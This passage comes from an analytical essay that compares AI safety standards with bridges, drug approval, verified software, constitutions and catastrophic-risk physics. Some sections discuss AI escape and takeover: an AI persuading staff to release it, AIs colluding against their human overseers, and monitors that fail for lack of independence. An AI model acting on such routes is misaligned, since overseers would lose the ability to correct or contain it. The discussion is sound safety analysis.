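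The bridge's 47 years of survival were weak evidence that it met the limit, because a bridge with a yearly collapse risk of 0.002921 has about an 87 percent chance of lasting that long. It would still have easily passed a standard based on track record. It had also survived one collision. Inspectors had rated its structure satisfactory in 2021 and 2023, and had found the pier protection in place and working.

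The Maryland Transportation Authority, which owned the bridge, had never made the calculation. AASHTO recommended it for older bridges, but neither AASHTO nor the federal government could compel an owner to do it. The NTSB found 68 other bridges, including the Golden Gate and the Brooklyn Bridge, whose owners had not made the calculation either, and urged them to do so.

By 25 November 2025, the owners had finished the calculation for 36 of the 68 bridges. They reported 22 under the limit and 14 over it, according to the NTSB's *Summary of Bridge Owner Responses to Safety Recommendations H-25-3 and H-25-4*, but the NTSB did not check these figures. Michigan's Mackinac Bridge, whose calculation was not finished by then, has since come in under the limit, according to The Mining Journal's *Report confirms Mackinac Bridge below threshold risk of collapse* (2026).

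So a substantial number of old bridges meet a limit that did not exist when they were designed. The other 14 do not, but the limit is less strict for old bridges. A new bridge on the national network must meet it before it is built, whereas an old one that fails can stay open while its owner plans improvements. A pessimist who uses bridge rules as a model for AI should cite the rule for new bridges.

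### What drug approval establishes

Under American law the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) may approve a new drug only if it is "safe and effective". FDA's *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products* (2023) explains that all drugs can have adverse effects, so the agency considers a drug safe if its benefits outweigh its risks. This standard has no single number comparable to the one-in-10,000 limit for bridges. In FDA's *Guidance Recap Podcast*, Jim Smith, who directs new drug policy at the agency, says that there is no set formula because every case is different. The FDA will accept a dangerous drug for a deadly disease that has no other treatment, but it tolerates much less risk in a preventive medicine for healthy people.

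The FDA also accepts some uncertainty when it decides whether to approve a drug, and its guidance gives the frequency of rare but serious side effects as an example of what may remain uncertain. One reason is that most of the main trials behind approvals enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, according to The Hospitalist. If a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 10,000, there is about a 90 percent chance that no case will occur in a trial that gives it to 1,000 people. If a million people then take the drug, about a hundred will develop liver failure. A six-month trial will also miss any injury that takes two years to appear, however many patients it enrols.

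The FDA approved natalizumab, a multiple sclerosis drug sold as Tysabri, after very promising trial results. A few months later, two patients developed a life-threatening brain infection that nobody had seen in the trials, and the manufacturer took the drug off the market. The FDA then reviewed the evidence and heard from patients, doctors and outside experts. It decided that the benefits still outweighed the risks and let the drug return, on condition that doctors regularly evaluate everyone who takes it. Under a no-failure standard, the second approval would be even harder to defend than the first, because by then the FDA knew about the infection.

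Downing, Shah, Aminawung and colleagues (2017) measured how often such surprises occur. They studied all 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010 and followed them until February 2017, for a median of 11.7 years. They counted withdrawals for safety reasons, new boxed warnings (the most serious warning on an American drug label) and FDA safety communications. They found 123 of these events, which affected 71 of the drugs, or 32 percent. Half of the affected drugs had their first event within 4.2 years of approval.

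Only three of the 222 drugs left the market. Scientific American identifies them as the anti-inflammatory Bextra and the bowel drug Zelnorm, both withdrawn over heart risks, and the psoriasis drug Raptiva, which raised the risk of a fatal brain infection. The other events were 61 boxed warnings and 59 safety communications, for problems that ranged from fairly minor to serious. An event does not mean the FDA was wrong to approve the drug, since the benefits may still outweigh the newly discovered harm.

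The remaining 68 percent did not meet a no-failure standard either. Downing and colleagues counted only dangers discovered after approval, so a drug whose label already listed severe side effects at approval could still be among the 68 percent. Their figure measures how much the regulators did not know, and is a poor measure of the total harm the drugs did.

Safety events were 3.8 times as frequent among psychiatric drugs as among others, and about twice as frequent among drugs that received accelerated approval, which lets a promising treatment reach patients on less complete evidence. A later count, *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, covers 52 cancer drugs that took this faster route between 2011 and 2020. The FDA took safety action after approval on 36 of them, or 69 percent, and two left the market for safety reasons. The two studies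 are not directly comparable, because the second includes every new entry in the warnings section of a label. Still, one would expect a regulator to accept more uncertainty about a drug for people who may die without it.

Tegmark proposes an "FDA for AI". If such an agency did as well with AI as the FDA does with drugs, roughly a third of the systems it approved would turn out within ten years to have a danger that called for a new warning. Doctors can act on a drug warning, and most patients have not yet been harmed when the FDA issues one. Pessimists who fear that AI could cause a total loss would need the agency to catch that danger before approving a system, which is more than the FDA achieves or attempts with drugs.

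### What a machine-checked proof leaves open

Most software reaches the public under a track-record standard at best. Companies test a program, release it, and fix the faults users find. In July 2024, a defective update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Aviation regulators are stricter and want a catastrophic failure of an aircraft system to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. No one could confirm that figure by testing alone, since a billion hours is about 114,000 years. The rules for the system's software instead prescribe how carefully its makers must design, review and test it.

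A few programs come with a much stronger guarantee, a mathematical proof, and they are the best candidates for a counterexample to premise 2. Ball said that regulators do not make anyone prove a negative, but a mathematician can sometimes prove one about a piece of code. The programmers first write a specification, an exact statement in formal logic of what the program may do. They then prove that the specification allows everything the program could do on any input, including inputs that no one has tested. A second program, the proof checker, verifies each step of the proof.

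The best-known example is seL4, an operating-system kernel, the core program that controls what other programs on a computer may access. Gerwin Klein and colleagues in Australia completed the proof of its roughly 8,700 lines of code in 2009. The proof depended on the hardware working correctly, the compiler (which translates source code into machine instructions) making no mistakes, and a few hundred lines of low-level code being right. If those conditions hold, it rules out whole families of faults, including the memory errors behind many break-ins. Later work extended the proof to the translated code for some processors, so it no longer depended on the compiler there.

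CompCert, a C compiler developed by Xavier Leroy and colleagues in France, is a good test of how well such a proof prevents errors. Its proof covers most of the translation from C to machine instructions. In 2011 Xuejun Yang and three colleagues at the University of Utah reported finding more than 325 bugs by giving randomly generated programs to a range of C compilers. Some were in CompCert, but those that produced wrong code were in its early stages, which the proof did not cover. CompCert also produced an unusable instruction, containing a number larger than the processor allows. The proof was valid, but it relied on a formal description of the processor that omitted this limit. After the developers fixed the bugs, the Utah group found no more wrong code from CompCert in about six years of computer time. CompCert was the only compiler they tested for which this was true.

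This is impressive evidence for proofs, but it also shows their limits. The bugs were in the parts that nobody had proved or in the description of the machine. Engineers still benefit greatly because they have far fewer places left to check, but a no-failure standard covers those places too.

Rowhammer, the memory attack that Yudkowsky and Soares mention on the website of *If Anyone Builds It*, shows that the description of the machine can be wrong in ways that the people who wrote it had no reason to suspect. A memory chip stores each bit as a tiny electric charge, in rows of cells packed closely together. A program that is forbidden to change one cell rapidly changes the cells on either side of it, and the electrical disturbance alters the cell between them. The program never writes to that cell, so it breaks no rule in the specification. In 2015 researchers at Google used this effect to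 give an ordinary program complete control of a computer. A proof that one program cannot alter another's memory assumes that memory changes only when something writes to it, and that assumption is false on a vulnerable chip.

Chip designers can add protection against rowhammer, and logicians can add the effect to their description of the hardware. But neither can prove that the new description includes everything the chip might do, because that is a question about a physical object. Yudkowsky and Soares's doubt about safety proofs therefore applies to a computer running seL4 as much as to a superintelligence, and it supports premise 2. Proofs are still useful, as CompCert's record shows.

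Labor used to be the main practical obstacle. The seL4 proof took about twenty person-years, including tool development, for a program that is tiny by modern standards. In 2026 AI systems can write long machine-checked proofs in days or weeks. Nobody has to trust the AI that wrote them, because the checker rejects any step that does not follow. This could close much of the gap that the Utah group exposed in CompCert, where programmers left parts unproved largely because the proofs were so laborious. Faster proof writing also makes it more practical to redo a proof whenever someone changes the program.

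Even when proofs are easy to produce, the specification may fail to rule out the right thing. Suppose a programmer requires only that a sorting program's output be in ascending order. A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list meets this requirement. The programmer must also require that the output contain the same items as the input, and the proof will not reveal the omission. An AI can suggest what is missing, but a person still has to judge whether the finished specification describes what people want.

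Two conditions are enough to define correct sorting, but nobody knows how to write down "does not cause a total loss" as a condition on the billions of numbers that make up a trained AI system. The condition would also have to cover how people and institutions respond to the system's output. Proofs are more useful for the ordinary software around an AI, such as the program meant to keep it off the internet. If that program is correct, the AI cannot get out through a bug in it, though it could still persuade an employee to let it out.

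### How large the tolerated failures are

Premise 2 is true of the no-failure standard. AASHTO and the FDA build the possibility of failure into their rules, and people who prove programs correct list the assumptions their proofs depend on. A bridge could meet the standard only if "failure" meant something the bridge could not cause in any circumstances, such as human extinction.

The premise that no technology could meet the standard is false if the standard allows a tolerable level of risk. New American bridges have to meet such a standard, and most of the old bridges whose owners had finished calculating the risk of ship strikes by November 2025 met it too. Optimists can therefore cite bridges against Yampolskiy, who wants a machine that never makes a mistake, but not against someone who asks AI developers to calculate the risk and show that it is below a stated limit, because bridge designers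 already do that. Drugs are a weaker precedent for that request, since the FDA sets no general limit and decides case by case.

All three fields can tolerate failures partly because each failure is limited in size. The Key Bridge collapse killed six people, and replacing the bridge will cost an estimated $4.3 billion to $5.2 billion. More people could have died if the pilots had not raised the alarm and police had not stopped traffic. The last vehicles cleared the bridge 48 seconds before the ship hit. A dangerous drug can harm many more people than a bridge, though usually over months or years in which doctors may notice. Software failures are the least contained, because every copy has the same fault and all of them can fail on the same morning, as computers running CrowdStrike's software did. A fault in a widely used AI model would spread in the same way.

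The survivors of a limited failure can also learn from it. In 1980 a freighter knocked down part of the Sunshine Skyway Bridge in Florida. The NTSB asked for design standards, eleven states helped pay for the research, and AASHTO published its first guide to ship collisions in 1991. Florida has since reported that the replacement bridge is under the limit. After a towboat collision brought down part of a highway bridge in Oklahoma in 2002, AASHTO added a measure of how well barriers protect the piers.

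Wildavsky would have recognised this as trial and error, but it was slow and left large gaps. The guide came eleven years after the Skyway collapse and was only advisory for existing bridges. Maryland's highway administration was on the committee that developed the 2009 edition, but fifteen years later the state still had not done the calculation for the Key Bridge.

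## Whether governments and people meet a no-failure standard

Governments are harder to make safe than bridges because the people inside them can look for weaknesses and exploit them. An official who wants more power, for example, can search the constitution for gaps and recruit helpers. James Madison and Karl Popper, two of the best-known writers on restraining rulers, both assumed that some rulers would be bad and that no design would stop all of them.

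### Madison and Popper on bad rulers

James Madison defended the draft American constitution in *The Federalist 51*, a newspaper essay of February 1788. "If men were angels, no government would be necessary," he wrote, and if angels governed, nobody would need to control them. Because people are not angels, he argued, a constitution has to give the government power over the governed and then "oblige it to controul itself". Madison considered the government's dependence on the people the main safeguard, but thought experience had shown the need for "auxiliary precautions".

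Madison's chief precaution was to divide power among departments and give the members of each both the legal means and a personal motive to resist the others. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition," he wrote. A senator who cares only about his own importance will still fight a president who tries to take over the Senate's work. This requires the departments to be independent, so Madison wanted the members of each to have as little say as possible in choosing the members of the others, and not to depend on them for pay. He made an exception for judges, because they need special qualifications, and expected permanent tenure to free them from whoever had appointed them.

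Madison also worried that a majority of citizens might oppress the rest. One remedy was a power independent of society, such as a hereditary king, but he called this a "precarious security" because such a power might side with the oppressors or turn on everyone. (The same objection applies to a benevolent superintelligence that keeps the peace among humans.) He preferred a large republic with so many competing interests that an unjust majority would be "very improbable, if not impracticable". In effect, he set a tolerable-risk standard but did not specify how much risk was tolerable.

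In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), the philosopher Karl Popper argues that political thinkers since Plato had started from the wrong question by asking who should rule. He considers answers such as "the best" or "the wisest" useless because nobody can count on getting such rulers. He asks instead how to organise institutions so that bad or incompetent rulers cannot do too much damage. His main test of a government is whether the people can remove it without bloodshed. In *On the Theory of Democracy* (1987), an article for Der Spiegel, he adds that a government the voters can remove has a strong incentive to keep them content, and loses that incentive once it knows they can't remove it.

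Popper expected even good institutions to fail sometimes. In his book, he concedes that a majority might vote to destroy democracy and that there is no foolproof way to avoid tyranny. In *The open society and its enemies revisited*, Popper (1988) wrote that it is "hard, if not impossible" to construct a constitution that safeguards against mistakes. He defended majority vote as very imperfect but the best procedure anyone had invented. Like Wildavsky, he cared more about correcting errors than about guaranteeing that none would occur.

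### The Enabling Act of 1933

Germany's constitutional checks failed within two months of Adolf Hitler's becoming chancellor. On 23 March 1933 the German parliament, the Reichstag, passed a law that let his government make laws without parliament's consent, even ones that violated the constitution. The law needed a two-thirds majority. According to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *The Enabling Act*, the Nazis kept all 81 Communist deputies and 26 of the 120 Social Democrats from taking their seats, and stationed members of their armed branches in the chamber to intimidate the others. The law passed by 444 votes to 94, as the Anne Frank House's *The Enabling Act* records, and only Social Democrats voted against it.

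The detentions alone do not explain the result, because 444 votes out of 645 would still have been slightly more than two-thirds if all 107 missing deputies had attended and voted no. German History in Documents and Images' *Enabling Act Adopted* reports that Hitler's coalition was 31 votes short of passing the law even with the Communists absent, so he bargained with the Center Party, which accepted the law in return for a promise to respect the integrity of the Catholic Church. The Supreme Court might have challenged a vote held with so many deputies under arrest, but it did not. Most judges thought the process was legitimate and considered themselves servants of the state.

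The law contained safeguards. It was due to lapse in April 1937, and it barred the government from making laws that affected the institutions of the Reichstag or the Reichsrat, the chamber that represented the German states. Hitler's government still abolished the Reichsrat within a year.

Popper compared institutions to fortresses, which must be "well designed and manned". The German constitution had too few defenders. It also allowed amendment by a two-thirds vote, so the same vote could destroy it. A designer could prevent this by forbidding amendments, but the next generation would then be unable to correct the designer's mistakes.

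Premise 2 is therefore true of governments. The optimists' case may be stronger here than with bridges, because nobody can calculate a constitution's yearly chance of collapsing into dictatorship and show that it is below a limit. But people accept that risk partly because they think having no government would be worse. They can decline to build a superintelligence without falling into anarchy, although optimists believe that declining has serious downsides.

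The Nazi dictatorship killed millions of people, far more than any bridge collapse or drug could. Nothing inside Germany had managed to stop it, and it ended in 1945 because other countries defeated it. If a disaster affected everyone, nobody would be left outside it to step in.

### Whether people could pass

Optimists can also apply premise 2 to individuals. Nobody has verified the values of any general, surgeon or president, yet societies give these people power over others' lives. If unverified values do not disqualify a person, the argument goes, they should not by themselves disqualify an AI. This parity argument is aimed at pessimists who say that developers must verify a powerful AI's values before building it.

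In 2023 the alignment researcher Quintin Pope, who then put the chance of doom from AI at about 5 percent, argued that certain inputs, such as extreme pain, starvation or exhaustion, would make any human behave badly, however moral, which would make everyone unsafe by a no-failure standard. He thought the better test was whether a person or an AI steers away from such inputs, as people do when they try to avoid being tortured into betraying their principles. He expected this tendency to be far easier to build into an AI than immunity to every possible attack.

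His test works well against outside attackers, such as users who try to trick a chatbot. It is less useful if the AI's values are already bad, because a system with bad values would also have reason to protect them from change.

Pope also objected to the "security mindset", the habit of assuming that a clever enemy will find any flaw in a system, which Yudkowsky had recommended for AI. Pope said it would be a terrible way to give children good values, and imagined a parenting book on how to prove that your children will have exactly the goals you intend. In computer security, a defence that stops 99 percent of new attacks soon stops almost none, because attackers adapt. Pope did not expect the same decline in a training method that gives an AI good values 99 percent of the time, because the training process is not an enemy looking for ways around the method.

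One reader, who lived with three small children, told Pope to look into childproofing. Parents who lock the medicine cabinet think about what could go wrong when a curious person explores the house, and they do so before anyone is poisoned. The reader admitted that childproofing isn't necessarily about values. To teach values, he suggested careful instruction with enough examples that children reliably infer the right rule.

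The reply about childproofing is correct but incomplete. A cabinet lock works whatever the child's values are, and parents can also rely on being stronger than a toddler and understanding the house better. Children learn to open the cabinet as they grow up, and by then parents are relying on the children's character, and on police and courts if that fails. Pessimists fear an AI that becomes able to bypass its safeguards when nothing like police and courts exists to restrain it.

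Pope agreed that a badly misaligned AI would itself be an adversary. He thought developers should aim for methods that don't create one, and need not defend against every possible malign intelligence. His critic answered that whether training produces an adversary depends on the data and goals developers choose, so developers should look for ways those choices could go wrong. The two therefore disagree mainly about how often ordinary training would produce an adversary, which comparisons with parents can't settle.

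### Carlsmith on distrusting human values

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks in *An even deeper atheism* (2024) whether the usual arguments for distrusting AI values apply to human values too. He starts from Yudkowsky's claim that value is "fragile", meaning that a future shaped by slightly wrong goals could be worth almost nothing. The argument for this claim is that two goals may agree in ordinary cases but diverge when someone pursues one of them to an extreme. For example, schools with higher test scores may usually teach better, but the school with the highest score in the country may have cheated. An AI with slightly wrong goals and enormous power would search all its options for such extremes.

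Carlsmith points out that nothing in this argument is specific to AI. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, and negative utilitarians, who want as little suffering as possible, would agree about most everyday choices, but with unlimited power the first group might fill the universe with bliss and the second might empty it. Some of Carlsmith's friends would accept an eternity of one perfect experience, or a life inside a pleasant simulation, both of which Yudkowsky gives as examples of worthless futures. Nate Soares predicts that the first artificial minds will be a tangle of conflicting drives and that their final goals will depend on the details of how they sort out the conflicts, which Carlsmith thinks is also a fairly good description of people.

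Taken to its conclusion, this reasoning implies that nobody can trust anybody else with the future, or even trust a later self who has read a book or fallen in love. Carlsmith does not endorse this conclusion. He thinks many humans would do far better with such power than an AI that turned everything into paperclips, the standard example of a worthless goal. One could avoid the conclusion by supposing that most humans would come to share similar values if they reflected for long enough. But he calls this a convenient empirical hypothesis that nobody has yet defended, and anyone who relies on it would have to explain why an AI trained on human writing would not come to share those values too.

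Carlsmith explains that the argument imagines a single agent with total control, which would be frightening whoever the agent was. Humans have never all wanted the same things, and they live together partly through checks and balances, so they don't have to find out what each would do as a dictator. To Carlsmith, the problem then starts to look more like balancing power than getting everyone's values right. This is very close to the question Popper proposed in place of "Who should rule?"

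This gives optimists only limited support, because Carlsmith also thinks AI might destroy existing balances of power. He criticises people who take comfort in the idea of many AIs with different values instead of one dictator. If all the AIs are indifferent to humans, and humans are too weak to bargain or fight, the AIs could reach a fair settlement among themselves that leaves humans out. He writes that those with good values need enough power to protect themselves, though they do not need to rule.

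One of his readers accepted that people fare badly if every powerful agent is indifferent to them, but denied that adding agents with different values generally makes things worse. The reader argued that population growth adds billions of such agents, yet few people would be better off in a world of 800 million. Another reader replied that most people do care about others to some extent. He guessed that about 1 percent are purely transactional and will cheat whenever it pays, and he shuddered to imagine a world where 90 percent were like that. If he is right, human institutions depend more on decent motives than Madison's line about ambition suggests, and nobody can assume that those institutions would work for agents who lack such motives.

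### Human checks and AI systems

Pessimists can accept that human values are unverified and still treat AI differently. They say that human power is limited because people die, are roughly equal in strength and intelligence, and need other people's cooperation, and that a superintelligence would escape these limits.

Death reliably ends an individual's hold on power. In Popper's telling, Oliver Cromwell became dictator in a revolution fought in the people's name, and England returned to monarchy after he died. But a regime can outlive its founder, as North Korea's has under three generations of one family. An AI could be copied and need never die, so people would lose even this protection unless they could still shut down every copy.

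The claim about equality depends on how much power intelligence brings. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* sets out the case for pessimism in order to look for gaps in it. One premise of that case is that far greater intelligence would give AI systems easier access to power and resources than humans have. Popper thought that rulers had rarely been above average in intelligence or morals. If so, intelligence is not enough to gain power among humans. That is weak evidence about superintelligence, though, because differences in intelligence among humans are small compared with the gap pessimists have in mind between humans and AI.

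Dependence on others is probably the most important of the three. Popper wrote that even the most powerful tyrant relies on secret police, henchmen and hangmen, and must make concessions to them, provided that no one man can gather enough physical power to dominate all the others. *Liberty by Design* argues that automation could remove this protection. Most soldiers would refuse to fire on civilians, and an institution fails if its workers leave, but a commander with a fully automated army need not worry about either. This danger comes from AI that obeys a human ruler, so it would remain even if developers solved the problem of AI values. Even without automation, the people whose cooperation a tyrant needs may give it, as happened with the Enabling Act.

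Optimists answer that people can put checks on AI systems too, by dividing tasks among several systems, requiring human approval for important actions, and keeping the power to shut a system down. *All Watched Over* (2026), a post on the blog Windows on Theory, predicts that AI will become far more intelligent than humans but denies that anyone must therefore accept AI dictators, "benevolent or otherwise". It also warns that power could become concentrated by default, because the military and economic advantages of giving AI more control would be hard to resist.

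Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* includes the aim that the company's models should not undermine appropriate human mechanisms for overseeing AI. A model that behaved this way would be much easier to correct. But this approach tries to give the model better motives, and Madison designed his precautions for cases where good motives are missing, so relying on it alone would again mean trusting the ruler's character.

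Using AI systems to watch one another is closer to Madison's scheme, but it could fail if the systems lack the independence he required. Copies of one model have the same faults, and a company that trains both the worker and its supervisor is like a single authority appointing two departments that are supposed to check each other. Different systems might also cooperate against the people they are meant to protect. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) describes a bargain that would be ideal for the AIs, in which they read each other's code and adopt a shared goal that reflects the bargaining power of each. The paper casts doubt on this happening so smoothly, since an AI might lie about which code it is running, and describes such close cooperation as unlikely while AIs are at roughly human level. On the website for their book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Won't AIs need the rule of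 law?* that AIs could coordinate without including humans, perhaps by building a joint successor. They also consider it plausible that a single AI would get far enough ahead to dominate its rivals.

To defeat the parity argument, pessimists need to show that a superintelligence would escape checks of this kind, either because it was too powerful or because the AIs doing the checking would join it. Pointing out that nobody has verified its values isn't enough, since nobody has verified any human's values either. Optimists need to show that the checks would hold against a system looking for ways around them, and that humans could still correct the system after one check failed. They don't need to show that no failure route exists, which nobody has done for a human government. But they would need evidence from AI systems, because every ruler in the human record was mortal and needed other people's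 help.

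## Cases where a possible global catastrophe had to be ruled out first

People can tolerate an occasional failed bridge, or even a failed constitution, because someone is left to rebuild. A few scientific projects have raised the possibility of a disaster that nobody would survive, and scientists tried to rule it out before going ahead. These projects are the best place to look for a counterexample to premise 2, the claim that nothing people rely on meets a no-failure standard.

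### Whether a bomb could set fire to the air

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller, who was working on the American atomic bomb project, worried that a bomb's explosion might be hot enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air. The energy released would heat the surrounding air and cause more fusion, until the whole atmosphere had burned. His colleague Hans Bethe found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculations. According to Nautilus, Bethe said in a 1982 interview that he had not believed in the danger "from the first minute".

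In a 1946 report, Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin compared how fast nitrogen reactions would add energy to a region of hot air with how fast the region would lose it. Most of the loss comes from hot electrons, which give off radiation that escapes because air is so transparent to it. The reaction can spread only if the gains exceed the losses, and the three physicists found that the losses were larger at every temperature.

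Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with one another, so the physicists deliberately overestimated the danger, assuming, for example, that any two nuclei that touched would react. They were still troubled that the safety margin shrank as the temperature rose. But only bombs far larger than any then under consideration could heat enough air to such temperatures, and in that much air the electrons would lose even more energy by colliding with the light around them.

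"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" (1946) concluded that it was "unreasonable to expect" a nuclear reaction to spread through the air, but did not prove that it was impossible. The report allowed for a remote chance that the air might burn in some less simple way, and called further work highly desirable because its argument was complex and experiments were lacking. It also warned that even a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres might cause a worldwide catastrophe through its shock and radioactive contamination. The report came a year after the first bomb test, so the test relied on earlier and rougher calculations. It also stayed secret until 1973, which kept outside physicists from looking for mistakes in it.

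Bethe made a simpler argument in an article that the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* put online in 2020. He compares the material around an exploding bomb with the inside of a star, where he says nuclear reactions are more frequent. Even there they are slow. He calculates that the Sun would need several million years to use up its carbon, whereas a bomb stays hot for a tiny fraction of a second.

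### Compton's limit

Arthur Compton, who ran the bomb project's laboratory in Chicago, is reputed to have set a numerical limit on this danger. According to Nautilus, the novelist Pearl Buck wrote in 1959 that Compton would let the project proceed only if calculations put the chance of igniting the air and sea below three in a million. If her account is right, he set a tolerable-risk standard for a total loss decades before anyone proposed such limits for AI.

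The evidence that Compton set this limit is thin. It comes from one magazine interview, published 14 years after the test, and people who retell the story disagree about what he said. In *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, the science journalist John Horgan gives the figure as one in three million, which is nine times smaller. In his version it is also the result of a calculation, not a limit set in advance. In *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis*, Horgan writes only that Compton "allegedly" told Buck this.

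When the physicist H.C. Dudley repeated the three-in-a-million figure in 1975, Bethe replied that no such probability had ever existed. Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes him: "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." The 1946 report doesn't give a numerical probability either. Compton may have had a limit in mind, but there is little evidence that the physicists doing the calculations used one. Bethe, at least, thought they had met the stricter no-failure standard for this one outcome.

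### Cosmic rays and the Large Hadron Collider

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, makes protons collide at almost the speed of light. Before it started up in 2008, critics worried that a collision might create a tiny black hole that would settle inside the Earth and swallow it.

CERN's safety report, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008), relies mainly on evidence from cosmic rays, fast particles from space that have been hitting the Earth, the Moon and the stars for billions of years. Many of them have more energy than the LHC can produce. If such collisions could destroy a planet or a star, astronomers would not see so many old ones. The comparison assumes that special relativity is correct, and the report notes that physicists have tested it accurately in the laboratory.

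One difference complicates the comparison. A cosmic ray hits matter that is standing still, so whatever it creates keeps moving fast and might pass straight through the Earth. In the LHC two beams meet head-on, and the debris could be slow enough to stay. The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano dealt with this in a paper that the safety report drew on. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, describe it as three arguments, each of which matters only if the ones before it fail:

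1. Several different physical theories imply that a tiny black hole would evaporate almost at once.
2. If it did not evaporate, it would probably keep its electric charge. Matter slows charged objects, so the Earth would have caught the black holes that cosmic rays make and would have been gone long ago.
3. If black holes could be both stable and uncharged, they would either take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it, or they would also have consumed white dwarfs. These are burnt-out stars dense enough to stop even fast black holes, and astronomers can see white dwarfs that are too old for that to be happening.

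Giddings and Mangano concluded that there was no risk "of any significance". The safety report went further, saying that black holes from the LHC "present no conceivable danger". *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal analysis, criticises this wording. It also points out that CERN's previous safety report, from 2003, had relied on evaporation, an argument that had since "taken a bad beating", and that the new case depended on eight particular white dwarfs. An honest safety review should replace a doubtful argument with a better one, although a reader could also conclude that CERN had decided on the answer and then looked for reasons.

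### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord and his co-authors, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had a more general worry. If a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, that figure holds only if the report's argument is sound. Let *X* stand for the catastrophe, *A* for a sound argument and ¬*A* for a flawed one. Then

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) P(*A*) + P(*X* | ¬*A*) P(¬*A*)

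where P(*X* | *A*) means the probability of *X* if *A* is true. Suppose the stated risk is one in a billion, the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and the risk is one in ten thousand if it is. The first term is then just under one in a billion. The second is a thousandth of one in ten thousand, or one in ten million. The total is about one in ten million, a hundred times the stated risk, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

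A smaller stated risk would barely change the total. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano, in a talk at Oxford, spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster. If that replaces one in a billion in the example, the total is still one in ten million. Calling the catastrophe impossible, as Bethe did, gives the same result, because it only sets P(*X* | *A*) to zero. So premise 2 holds even in these cases if "shown" means shown beyond any possibility of error.

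The failure rate of careful arguments is hard to measure. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They also discuss the RHIC, an earlier American collider. Physicists had calculated a chance of less than two in a billion per year that it would turn the Earth into "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that might convert ordinary matter on contact. The calculation took about 30 steps, so a one-in-10,000 chance of error at each step would mean about a 0.3 percent chance of an error somewhere in it.

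When the RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark (who later debated Dean Ball about AI) and the philosopher Nick Bostrom found a gap in its safety case. The Earth's survival is weak evidence that planet-destroying events are rare, because people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and bounded the risk even more tightly, at less than one in a trillion per year. The gap turned out to be harmless, but nobody knew that during those first five years.

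A mistake about the Castle Bravo test did cause harm. In March 1954 the United States exploded a thermonuclear bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers expected about 6 megatons, but it produced 15. In *Which Future?*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2026) explains that the fuel contained two forms of lithium, and the designers believed that only lithium-6 would add to the explosion. Lithium-7 reacted too. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died. Nielsen is glad that the physicists' mistake was about lithium rather than nitrogen.

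The nitrogen calculation had some protection against this kind of error. Castle Bravo's designers tried to predict the yield, while Teller and his co-authors tried to find an upper limit on the danger and overstated every part of it they knew about. But overstating the known reactions does not help if someone has left one out, as Castle Bravo's designers did with lithium-7. Teller's group did look for omissions, and considered, for example, whether steam from a heated ocean would supply hydrogen that reacted with the nitrogen.

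Ord's group also tested whether the LHC's risk was acceptable. They supposed that society would tolerate at most 1,000 expected deaths from the collider. With 6.5 billion people alive, the chance of disaster then had to be below about 1.5 in ten million. Even if the safety argument had only a one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be under 0.15 percent, and they thought nobody had shown that it was. This is the least convincing part of their paper. They admit that people have very little idea how likely disaster would be if the argument were flawed, and one can reach almost any verdict on the LHC by choosing a different value for that chance.

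As a practical remedy, Ord's group suggests finding several independent arguments. If three arguments each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing, and the failures are unrelated, the chance that all three fail is one in a billion. Giddings and Mangano's arguments share too much physics for that figure to apply, but having all three is still much safer than relying on evaporation alone. CERN started the collider without the further analysis that Ord's group wanted, and the collider has not caused a catastrophe.

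Some people told them that their reasoning would forbid even dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that this won't destroy the world. They answered that there is no plausible way for a falling pencil to do so, and that *not* dropping it seems just as likely to, so the two risks cancel out. The complaint is a small version of the optimists' reductio, and the answer works for most everyday activities. Pessimists would say that the answer fails for superintelligence because they have described how the disaster could happen. Optimists who want to use it there have to show either that this account is implausible or that going without superintelligence is about as dangerous.

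### Mirror bacteria

Physicists allowed the bomb and the collider to go ahead. Biologists have recently considered a possible global catastrophe and reached the opposite decision.

Many molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. All known life uses the same form of DNA and the same form of the amino acids in its proteins. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of both. Nobody can make one yet, and experts quoted in BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* think it would take another 10 to 30 years.

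In December 2024 a group of 38 scientists, some of whom had hoped to create mirror bacteria themselves, warned against creating them. In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) argue that immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules and would probably respond poorly to reversed ones. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect mirror bacteria. Mirror bacteria would have trouble digesting much of what other organisms produce, but they could live on nutrients that have no distinct mirror image, as the common gut bacterium *E. coli* can. The group could not rule out that mirror bacteria would spread through many ecosystems and kill a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans.

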